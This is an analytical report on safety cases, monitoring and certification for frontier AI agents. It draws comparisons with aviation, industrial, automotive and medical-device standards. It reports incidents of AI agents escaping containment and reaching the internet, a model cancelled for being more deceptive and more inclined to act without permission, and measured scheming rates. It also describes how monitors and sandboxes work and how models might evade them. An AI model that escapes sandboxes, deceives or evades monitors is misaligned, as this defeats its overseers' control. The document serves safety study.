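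That claim assumed that the sandboxes would contain the models being tested. OpenAI has now concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It did have monitoring, but concentrated it on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous uses. OpenAI acknowledged in August that this monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. In the runs it did not cover, the company had less protection if the sandbox failed.

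DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a republished *New York Times* report, describes e-mails in which two employees told executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

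After the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored these workloads one at a time under stricter isolation, designed so that no single breach would give access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release.

OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. For Astra, it monitors all tool use. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

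The August arrangements could still leave an agent an hour in which to do harm, even if OpenAI met its targets. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. Staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. By contrast, the robot's monitor acts before the collision, and the refund machine checks each payment before making it.

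In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models. The harm appears to have been slight, but containment had failed again after two months of work to strengthen it.

OpenAI said in November that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so that engineers can find weaknesses first. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the system automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

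These changes deal with both the barrier and the lack of a second layer behind it. They still depend on the first claim in the control sketch, that the red team is as resourceful as the next model.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

A model can do harm during training, whereas safety engineers usually worry about a product once it is in use. During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools for many hours before anyone knows how it will behave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, therefore proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

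The guidelines apply only to this stage of training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, and do not cover use by employees or customers. They recommend several technical measures:

- Developers should check the training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to get a high score.
- They should track how often models recognise a test, and set limits beyond which they won't proceed.
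- The automated graders that reward the model shouldn't see its written reasoning. Otherwise, the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and make it useless to monitors.
- They should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

Several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. Managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

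Giving the head of safety a veto is better than a system in which warnings can be overridden to meet a deadline. But all three reviewers work for the company that wants the model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would prefer to give the board and technical staff vetoes too, so that the power is not held at only one level of management.

OpenAI admits that the proposal falls short of practice in aviation and nuclear power. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of those fields is hard because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Mowshowitz thinks that carrying out the full list would put the company far ahead of where it is today but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if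 a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Aviation similarly investigates near misses, and doing so would be especially useful for AI because serious accidents should be too rare to learn from.

In the November account, the reviews extend beyond training. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. It relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it knows least about the model's inclinations, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement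 with four firms*.

Such reviews depend on staff who are willing to object. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, and Tomek Korbak, the lead author on the control sketch. In an open letter, Korbak and colleagues warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and left the rules unclear. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't check either account, but a right to dissent doesn't protect employees who believe that using it could get them fired, even if they are wrong.

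### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has developed a similar document. Its May 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made published risk reports a central part of it.

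For example, in a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 could, through its own actions, contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as by secretly sabotaging safety research. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals (an argument from trust) and that it couldn't carry out complicated sabotage undetected (an argument from inability). Anthropic did not consider these two arguments sufficient, so it also examined the most likely routes to harm one by one.

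The report is more candid than a document written only to obtain approval, since it states a remaining risk and moderate confidence. However, "very low" is a judgement rather than a rate, so another company could use the same words with much weaker evidence.

### A critique from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. Both founding papers justify safety cases by their use in other industries. That justification does not apply if the new cases leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

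Feakins and colleagues mainly object that many frontier safety cases start too late. These cases consist of tests on a finished model and an argument that the results justify releasing it. Clymer and colleagues explicitly focus on deployment decisions, although they say that developers could adapt their framework to training. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which engineers test, for instance against bird strikes, but trust because of decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm.

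This is a fair description of much of the early work, and OpenAI's guidelines partly address it by requiring an argument before training continues. But the guidelines apply only from reinforcement learning onward. By then, the model has already learned from a vast collection of text, and it is too late for the developers to leave out material such as detailed instructions for making a nerve agent.

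The engine comparison is limited because nobody can calculate how much a change in training data reduces the chance that a model will deceive its users. Engineers know how a thicker fan blade changes an engine's resistance to bird strikes, but AI developers have to test the model to find out the effect of such a change. Records of careful decisions are still useful evidence, though they support less of the argument for a model than for an engine.

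The critics also object to how AI researchers choose hazards. If only thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage count as a catastrophe, it is unclear when a known fault becomes a hazard. A model trained towards slightly wrong goals might give flattering advice in one setting and cause a disaster in another. A hazard log, a running list of hazards and the actions taken on each, would record the fault in both settings.

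Some of their complaints are about notation. In one template for arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks is linked directly to evidence, with no argument in between. The gap matters because the missing argument is where someone would have to explain why success in a few tests rules out every new attack. A similar gap let the warehouse robot's makers overlook reflective clothing.

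Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues also object that British defence authorities have already rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. This objection is less persuasive, because Haddon-Cave's risk case was the safety case itself, with a new name and a more sceptical starting point. Clymer and colleagues propose a second document, written by a critic, which is a sensible precaution against confirmation bias.

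They also criticise researchers who treat a company's safety culture as relevant only for weaker models. They argue that more capable and less transparent models probably need safer organisations around them. The ignored warnings before the Hugging Face attack support this argument.

### The worked alternative

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative by outlining an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two example hazardous events below it are the model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which the model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument divides into controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, and each claim is supported by references to data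 or results.

A risk assessment comes before the diagram. Engineers first try to remove each hazard, then reduce what they can't remove, and finally record what remains and who accepts it. For the weapons example, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. The training text contains relevant science, and there is too much of it to remove everything dangerous.
2. The developers train the model on people's ratings of its answers so that it refuses harmful requests. This reduces the risk, but users still find ways around it.
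3. They then use deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, to reduce the remaining risk.
4. The person responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects such as a model that has learned to flatter the people who rate it.

This structure makes the weak points easier to find. An assessor can ask why the developers kept a particular set of laboratory manuals in the training text, a decision that a list of test scores would not show. The example illustrates the form of an argument but doesn't establish that any real model is safe, because its evidence comes from published research and not from one product.

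It also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming. If 1% meant one task in a hundred, an agent that handled 1,000 tasks a day would scheme about ten times a day. The measured rate may also be too low if the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested.

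The critics acknowledge that if a model might cause human extinction, the usual measure of risk, probability multiplied by severity, seems to be infinite. They turn to a British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner of a risk stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no effort is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss, so someone still has to decide what chance of catastrophe is tolerable, and for whom.

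### Whether safety engineering transfers

Some AI safety researchers think the field should borrow less from safety engineering. An airliner is hard to make safe because it has a huge number of parts, but engineers understand the parts and can test them. An agent may consist of one model that nobody understands, with fairly simple software around it. In their view, the danger is that the model, or a person using it, works against the safeguards, as a disloyal employee might.

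The difference matters most when estimating probabilities. A crack in a wing grows at the same speed whether or not an inspector is looking, so inspections give a fair estimate of how common cracks are. A model trying to evade a monitor may wait until the monitor is switched off. Feakins and colleagues' own sources partly support this objection. When they criticise the idea of a "national security safety case", they cite earlier work from York on the significant differences between arguing for safety and arguing for security.

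One reply is that AI systems don't have to be adversaries. Alignment research aims to build models that do not work against their developers, and if it succeeded, a more conventional safety case might be enough. A researcher who had raised the objection admitted he had overlooked this possibility. For now, though, developers can't show that a powerful model won't work against them, so they can't yet use this approach.

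Other supporters say that safety cases can be justified without the comparison with aircraft. They argue that requiring companies to show that their risks are acceptable would give them a reason to invest in safety research and reduce the competitive pressure to rush. Opponents worry that the regulator would have great freedom to decide what counts as an adequate case. Politicians or companies could press the regulator to approve a weak one, which would be harder to do under a fixed rule.

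The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. A sandbox designed for faulty software is poorly suited to a model that can look for a way out, and failure rates from ordinary use would not have revealed that. But conventional hazard analysis can find the kind of monitoring gaps involved. An analyst who asked what would happen if the sandbox failed would have wanted a second barrier for every run, without needing a theory of the model's motives.

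### Greenblatt's argument about time

Even researchers who like safety cases may doubt that companies will manage them soon enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in early 2025 that high-assurance safety cases are unlikely if AI progresses quickly. He considers a demanding standard, under which a company's activities must carry less than a 0.25% chance of an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime. If companies build and use, within four years, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, he thinks there is less than a 20% chance that any of them will meet this standard.

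He gives two main technical reasons. First, a company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable states, because a thief could run a stolen model without any safeguards. He considers that level of protection very unlikely within four years. Second, the company would have to rule out scheming, which the available evidence can't do convincingly.

He illustrates the second reason with estimates that he calls optimistic. He gives around a 15% chance that every kind of evidence turns out well, in which case he might put the probability of scheming at 3%. The company would then need safeguards that cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction is infeasible without measures that would make the company uncompetitive.

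Greenblatt estimates that earlier AI systems might add about six years' worth of work to the research, but about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need strong safety cases themselves. These figures are personal estimates, and someone who thought scheming much less likely would reach a different conclusion. The structure of the argument is more robust, because a company has to meet every requirement and can fail by missing one.

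Greenblatt also expects that companies would proceed without an adequate safety case, because a pause might have to last many years and a company that paused alone would fall behind. He wouldn't want even a more responsible company to pause alone, since it could use its powerful models to reduce the dangers created by others. He prefers work that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safeguards are best, and fears that people will otherwise build tests that don't affect what companies do, even when the results are bad.

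Feakins and colleagues respond to his criticism that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They argue that this is an objection to safety cases done badly, and that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is a good answer to the criticism about thinking, but it doesn't make scheming or theft by a hostile state easier to rule out.

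Another reply is that companies should start writing safety cases while this is still fairly easy. If customers and governments come to expect one with every model, they will find it hard to ignore a company that fails to produce one for a more dangerous model. This could work, but reviewers could also get into the habit of approving weak arguments while the cases are easy.

Events in 2026 partly tested Greenblatt's predictions. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. Bad results changed what a company did, in this case at least. However, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because users wouldn't have liked the model. The company's two-week pause in August also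 fits Greenblatt's expectation that safety would cause only short delays.

OpenAI itself now points to competition as an obstacle. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, the company says that pausing training weakened its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose common standards that would require every developer to prove it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

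## Certification standards, independent assessment and changes after approval

A common standard of the kind OpenAI proposes would require someone other than the developer to judge whether a model meets it. In established industries, certification serves this purpose. Fisher and colleagues define it as an independent body's decision on whether a system complies with regulations, and call it a legal rather than a scientific assessment. The certifying body uses standards as guidance on what proves compliance, but most existing standards contain little about autonomy. A company that wants to put a neural network on an aircraft therefore has to wait for a new standard or negotiate a special arrangement with the regulator.

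### What the aviation standards lack

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write the standard that aviation lacked for machine learning. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), known as AIR6988, reviews whether current standards suit machine learning. The committee's later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarizes the problem as three gaps: machine learning starts from data instead of written requirements, people can't directly understand the design of a trained network, and engineers can't trace its weights to functions the aircraft needs.

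Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from AIR6988, including whether the training data is sufficient and how conventional systems should handle a component whose accuracy is statistical.

### Tracing data instead of code

The committee's draft standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, describes a W-shaped life cycle, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, engineers define the conditions in which the network must work, collect data, train the network and verify it. In the second, they install the network on the aircraft's computer and check that it still behaves as it did in training. DO-178C continues to govern the installed software.

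Developers link the operating conditions to the data, the data to the trained network, and the network to the installed program, instead of linking each requirement to lines of code. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) applied an early draft to a ground-based camera used to detect intruding drones. They first listed the operating conditions: drones between half a metre and a metre in size, in towns or countryside, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., in sunny or slightly cloudy weather. They then translated these into properties of the images, such as brightness and the size and position of objects.

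The list exposed a fault in their data. Drones could appear anywhere in the camera's view, but 70% of those in the original images were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on these images might have learned to associate drones with that area and missed one entering from the side. Belcaid and colleagues cropped the images differently to move the drones around, and also varied the backgrounds and brightness. The final collection was more than three times as large as the original.

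An auditor could find this fault by comparing the data with the list, without understanding the network's weights. The method is limited, though, because twenty croppings of one photograph only show the same drone in twenty positions. Belcaid and colleagues enlarged the collection before dividing it into training and test images. Unless they kept all croppings of each photograph together, the test may have included drones that were also in the training images.

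### Checking the installed copy

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating how much rounding difference between the training and aircraft computers is acceptable. Engineers could instead repeat every test on the aircraft computer or try to reproduce the training software exactly, but both are expensive.

Suppose a network estimates a helicopter's distance from a landing pad, and the error must never exceed 5 metres. On the test data, the trained network's largest error is 4.6 metres. The installed network's error can't be larger than the trained network's error plus the difference between the two networks:

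installed error ≤ trained error + difference

A difference of up to 0.4 metres is therefore acceptable. Other requirements may allow only a smaller difference. If the average error must stay within 1.5 metres of zero and the trained network's average is 1.3 metres, the difference must not exceed 0.2 metres. If the trained network only just meets a limit, the installed one may have to match it exactly.

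Valot and colleagues describe four levels of detail at which engineers can specify the network. The first gives only the mathematics. The second adds the number format, because formats have limits: a signed 8-bit integer, for example, can't exceed 127. The third fixes the order of calculations, since adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the total. The fourth specifies which part of the processor does each calculation, which allows an exact copy. Each level reduces how much the copy can differ from the original, but takes more work.

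The calculation covers only the test data, so the two networks could differ by more than 0.4 metres on a new image. It also can't reveal faults that both networks share. If the trained network mistakes a car park for a landing pad, a perfect copy will make the same mistake.

The draft standard lets auditors trace the data and confirm that the aircraft carries the right network, but it doesn't explain what the weights do. The committee has therefore limited the first edition to networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and to functions up to Level C. A developer couldn't use it for the airliner's spoilers, which need Level A software.

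According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. The agency wants applicants to show, for example, how large the network's errors are likely to be and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

For now, the FAA agrees on the evidence with each applicant separately. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only Level D. The case shows that an applicant can get such evidence accepted for an advisory network, which is much less safety-critical than one that flies the aircraft.

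### Where the aviation rules stand

The new standard has repeatedly missed its publication dates. In 2024, Belcaid and colleagues expected a first version in the second quarter of 2025. By August 2025, the committee was aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

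EASA is writing its own rules in parallel. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act, that cover AI that assists people and AI that makes decisions under human oversight. A second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, but as of September EASA had not published its responses or the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

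| Document | Latest known status | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AIR6988, the statement of gaps | Published in April 2021 | Contains no method for approval |
| ED-324/ARP6983, the draft standard | Draft in October 2026, due 31 December | Learning in service, reinforcement learning, Levels A and B |
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's proposed specifications | Comments closed, not yet adopted in September 2026 | Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based AI, generative AI |
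| EASA's AI Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Guidance only, with no legal force |

Generative AI includes language models, so neither ED-324 nor the proposed EASA specifications offer a route to approval for a language-model agent. BDI agents probably count as knowledge-based AI, which EASA has also postponed, but their developers need a new standard less because DO-178C can already apply to hand-written decision logic.

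The concept paper goes further than the proposed rules. EASA (2026) says the paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which no person may be present. It sets objectives but doesn't prescribe how to meet them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, found this a problem in the paper's previous issue, under which developers must define a network's operating conditions with little guidance on how to do so.

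### Industrial machines and cars

The industrial standard IEC 61508 predates modern neural networks. Its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and says little else about AI. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that sorts AI components into three classes:

- Engineers can assure a Class I component with existing safety standards.
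- They can assure a Class II component if they add suitable methods to fill the gaps.
- They have no known way to assure a Class III component well enough.

The report also considers how a system uses the component. A network that decides when to stop a press needs much stronger evidence than one that schedules the press's maintenance. A small decision tree that an engineer can read would probably be in Class I. The warehouse robot's camera would probably be in Class II if its makers can justify their data and tests. A language-model agent in sole charge of a safety function would very likely be in Class III.

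Technical reports cannot set requirements, so ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements the existing car safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, argue that it is safe enough and keep monitoring it after cars go on sale. The standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy for all pedestrian detectors, so developers have to justify a figure for each use.

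TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 both start from a component with a defined function, such as detecting pedestrians. Neither explains how to approve an agent that chooses its own tools and receives new tasks after release.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide the work that an autonomous system takes over from a person into three layers and match verification methods to each. Reactions are the low-level responses that keep a machine under control. Rules are written instructions for known situations. Principles guide decisions when the rules conflict or don't cover the situation.

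One of their examples is an uncrewed aircraft in civilian airspace. Suppose its engine fails over a town.

| Layer | What the aircraft must do | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Keep gliding at a safe speed | Mathematical analysis of the controls, simulation, flight tests |
| Rules | Report the emergency and keep clear of other aircraft | Model checking of the decision program |
| Principles | Choose a landing place when every option breaks some rule | Model checking of the priorities, after people have agreed on them |

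An autonomous aircraft might have to choose between landing on a busy road and landing on a lake. Landing on the road could save the aircraft but kill somebody, while landing on the lake would destroy only the aircraft. A model checker can establish that the agent controlling the aircraft always puts people before property, provided it correctly believes that there are people on the road, but not that this is the right priority. Fisher and colleagues explicitly leave it to others to decide what makes a decision good.

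The division resembles how society approves pilots. A medical examination and flying lessons deal with reactions, a written exam tests the rules, and granting a licence means trusting the pilot's judgement. The division also gives regulators a reason to ask why a system acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has stored the wrong speed limit with one that speeds to avoid an accident. The first car needs its data corrected. The second may have made a sensible choice, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to permit it. They note that German law at the time did not allow drivers to break the speed limit even to save a life.

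The framework suits agents whose designers keep the three layers separate, as in the BDI aircraft. A language-model agent may use the same weights to interpret a request, apply company policy and settle a conflict between two policies. An assessor then has no separate rule program or list of priorities to check. Developers can move some rules into a permission layer, but the agent still needs judgement for cases the rules don't cover.

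### How the 737 MAX passed

An independent assessor can be wrong if the developer supplies outdated information or if the assessor and developer accept the same bad assumption. Both happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which went through an established certification process before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The flight-control function involved, known as MCAS, moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the airflow. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

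Boeing classed a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore didn't require a second sensor. Boeing chose this classification because it expected pilots to notice the tail's movement within seconds, counter it with switches on the control column and, if it continued, cut power to the motor driving it.

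The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor. In the accidents, the pilots also faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept its assumption about pilots despite this test result.

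Boeing also changed MCAS during development. At first, the system worked only at high speed, could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time, and activated only if a second kind of sensor detected a hard manoeuvre. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees based on the angle sensor alone. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

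Part of the difficulty was that Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The FAA has long delegated work this way because manufacturers have more specialists and know their products better. This spares the regulator from duplicating a company's whole engineering department, but the people doing the checking depend on that company for their pay and promotion. Some of these Boeing employees reported pressure from managers.

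The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. A month later, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated staff and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The law also requires the FAA to check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the approval of new safety-critical features.

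Agent developers often make the same kind of assumption when they rely on a person to approve an action. For the online shop, someone would need to test whether administrators notice a dangerous deletion when forty other requests are waiting. EASA (2026) similarly warns authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role with suitable training, alerts and means of intervening.

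### Who checks language-model agents

No regulator certifies general-purpose language-model agents as the FAA certifies aircraft, so outsiders depend mostly on what developers publish. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined 30 widely used agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about third-party tests for 23. Only four had a safety document written specifically for the agent.

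Developers may have run tests without publishing them. Many of the agents also use models from larger companies, which publish test results for the model itself. But those results don't show how the model behaves when another company connects it to a browser, a mailbox and a payment system. Similarly, in aviation, an engine's approval doesn't cover the aircraft that uses it.

Several efforts aim to increase outside scrutiny of AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 is one of a new group of laws that call for audits, and a Standards Authority for Frontier AI is planned. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy, a company with a weak policy may get a good report. Judging whether the agent is safe requires an agreed standard, and aviation's experience suggests that writing one could take many years.

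Some AI companies have also committed to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. They can examine unreleased models, talk to staff and see changes as they happen, whereas the FAA's certification engineers missed changes to MCAS. OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations are a step towards this. But evaluators who need the company's permission to enter, publish or continue their work are less independent than a regulator who can withhold approval.

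Under IEC 61508, the greater the danger, the more independent the assessor must be. At SIL 1, a colleague who didn't do the work can assess it, while at SIL 4 the assessor must belong to a separate organisation. A similar scale for agents could let a company review its own meeting scheduler but require an outside assessor for an agent that controls a hospital's drug pumps.

### What happens when the system changes

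An approval covers only one version of a system, so engineers who change ordinary aircraft software do a change impact analysis. Suppose the makers of the spoiler software want to shorten its delay from 0.5 to 0.4 seconds. They follow the trace records from the delay to the requirements, code and tests that depend on it, and repeat the affected checks. They also ask the safety engineers whether a shorter delay could let sensor bounce raise the spoilers too early. If a change could appreciably affect the aircraft's safety, the regulator has to approve it.

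The method works when engineers can tell what a change affects. The MCAS code met its new requirements, but Boeing's safety assessment did not fully account for how much farther the software could now move the stabilizer. A small change to a program can greatly increase the harm it could cause, so engineers have to reassess the hazards as well as the code.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA's guidance requires an impact analysis even when a neural network's weights are moved unchanged to a different computer. Retraining is harder to assess because it can alter every weight at once. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 500 people in 10,000 test images before retraining and 400 afterwards. Of those 400, 150 may be people whom the old version detected. If most of those 150 use wheelchairs, the new version is more dangerous for wheelchair users. Testers should therefore compare the two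 versions image by image and look for a pattern in the new errors.

A supplier may replace the model behind a language-model agent every few weeks. If a full assessment takes twelve weeks and a new model arrives every four, three newer models will have appeared by the time the assessor approves the first. The operator can keep using the approved version, but the supplier may stop supporting it, and attackers may learn its weaknesses. An operator that switches immediately will be running a version that nobody has assessed.

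One solution is to make the most important safety claims depend on a program outside the model, as the shop's £50 refund limit does. The engineers can then keep their test results for the refund program and concentrate on whether the new model could reach the payment system by another route. They still have to retest whether the model gives refunds to the right people.

### Approving changes in advance

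The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers another solution for medical devices that use AI. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The example here is software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays.

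| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might write |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain the network with images from two more brands of X-ray machine |
| Modification protocol | Test it on 2,000 new images from five hospitals, and release it only if it finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs overall and 90% for each brand |
| Impact assessment | More training on new brands could reduce accuracy on old ones, so test every brand separately |

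If the retrained network finds 94% of cases overall but only 87% on one of the old machines, the manufacturer can't release it under this plan. If the manufacturer wants the software to detect tumours too, it has to submit a new application, because that would change the device's intended use.

The plan makes frequent updates practical without letting the manufacturer switch to an easier test after seeing the results. It works well here because the software has one task and doctors can establish the right answer for each image. The FDA also reviews the limits before anyone knows whether the next version will meet them.

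The shop could write a similar plan for its database agent, accepting a new model only if the agent completes a fixed set of tasks, withstands attacks based on the latest known methods and makes no unapproved deletion in a copy of the database. This would be much better than accepting every update automatically. But the X-ray network can only report on images, whereas a new language model may have abilities that the old one lacked. A model that had learned to find security holes in the database software could pass every test in the plan and still be able to delete records without using the deletion tool. The plan would need to require a full assessment of the agent whenever a new model adds a substantial ability, and the shop would need the model's supplier or an outside evaluator to report any such ability.
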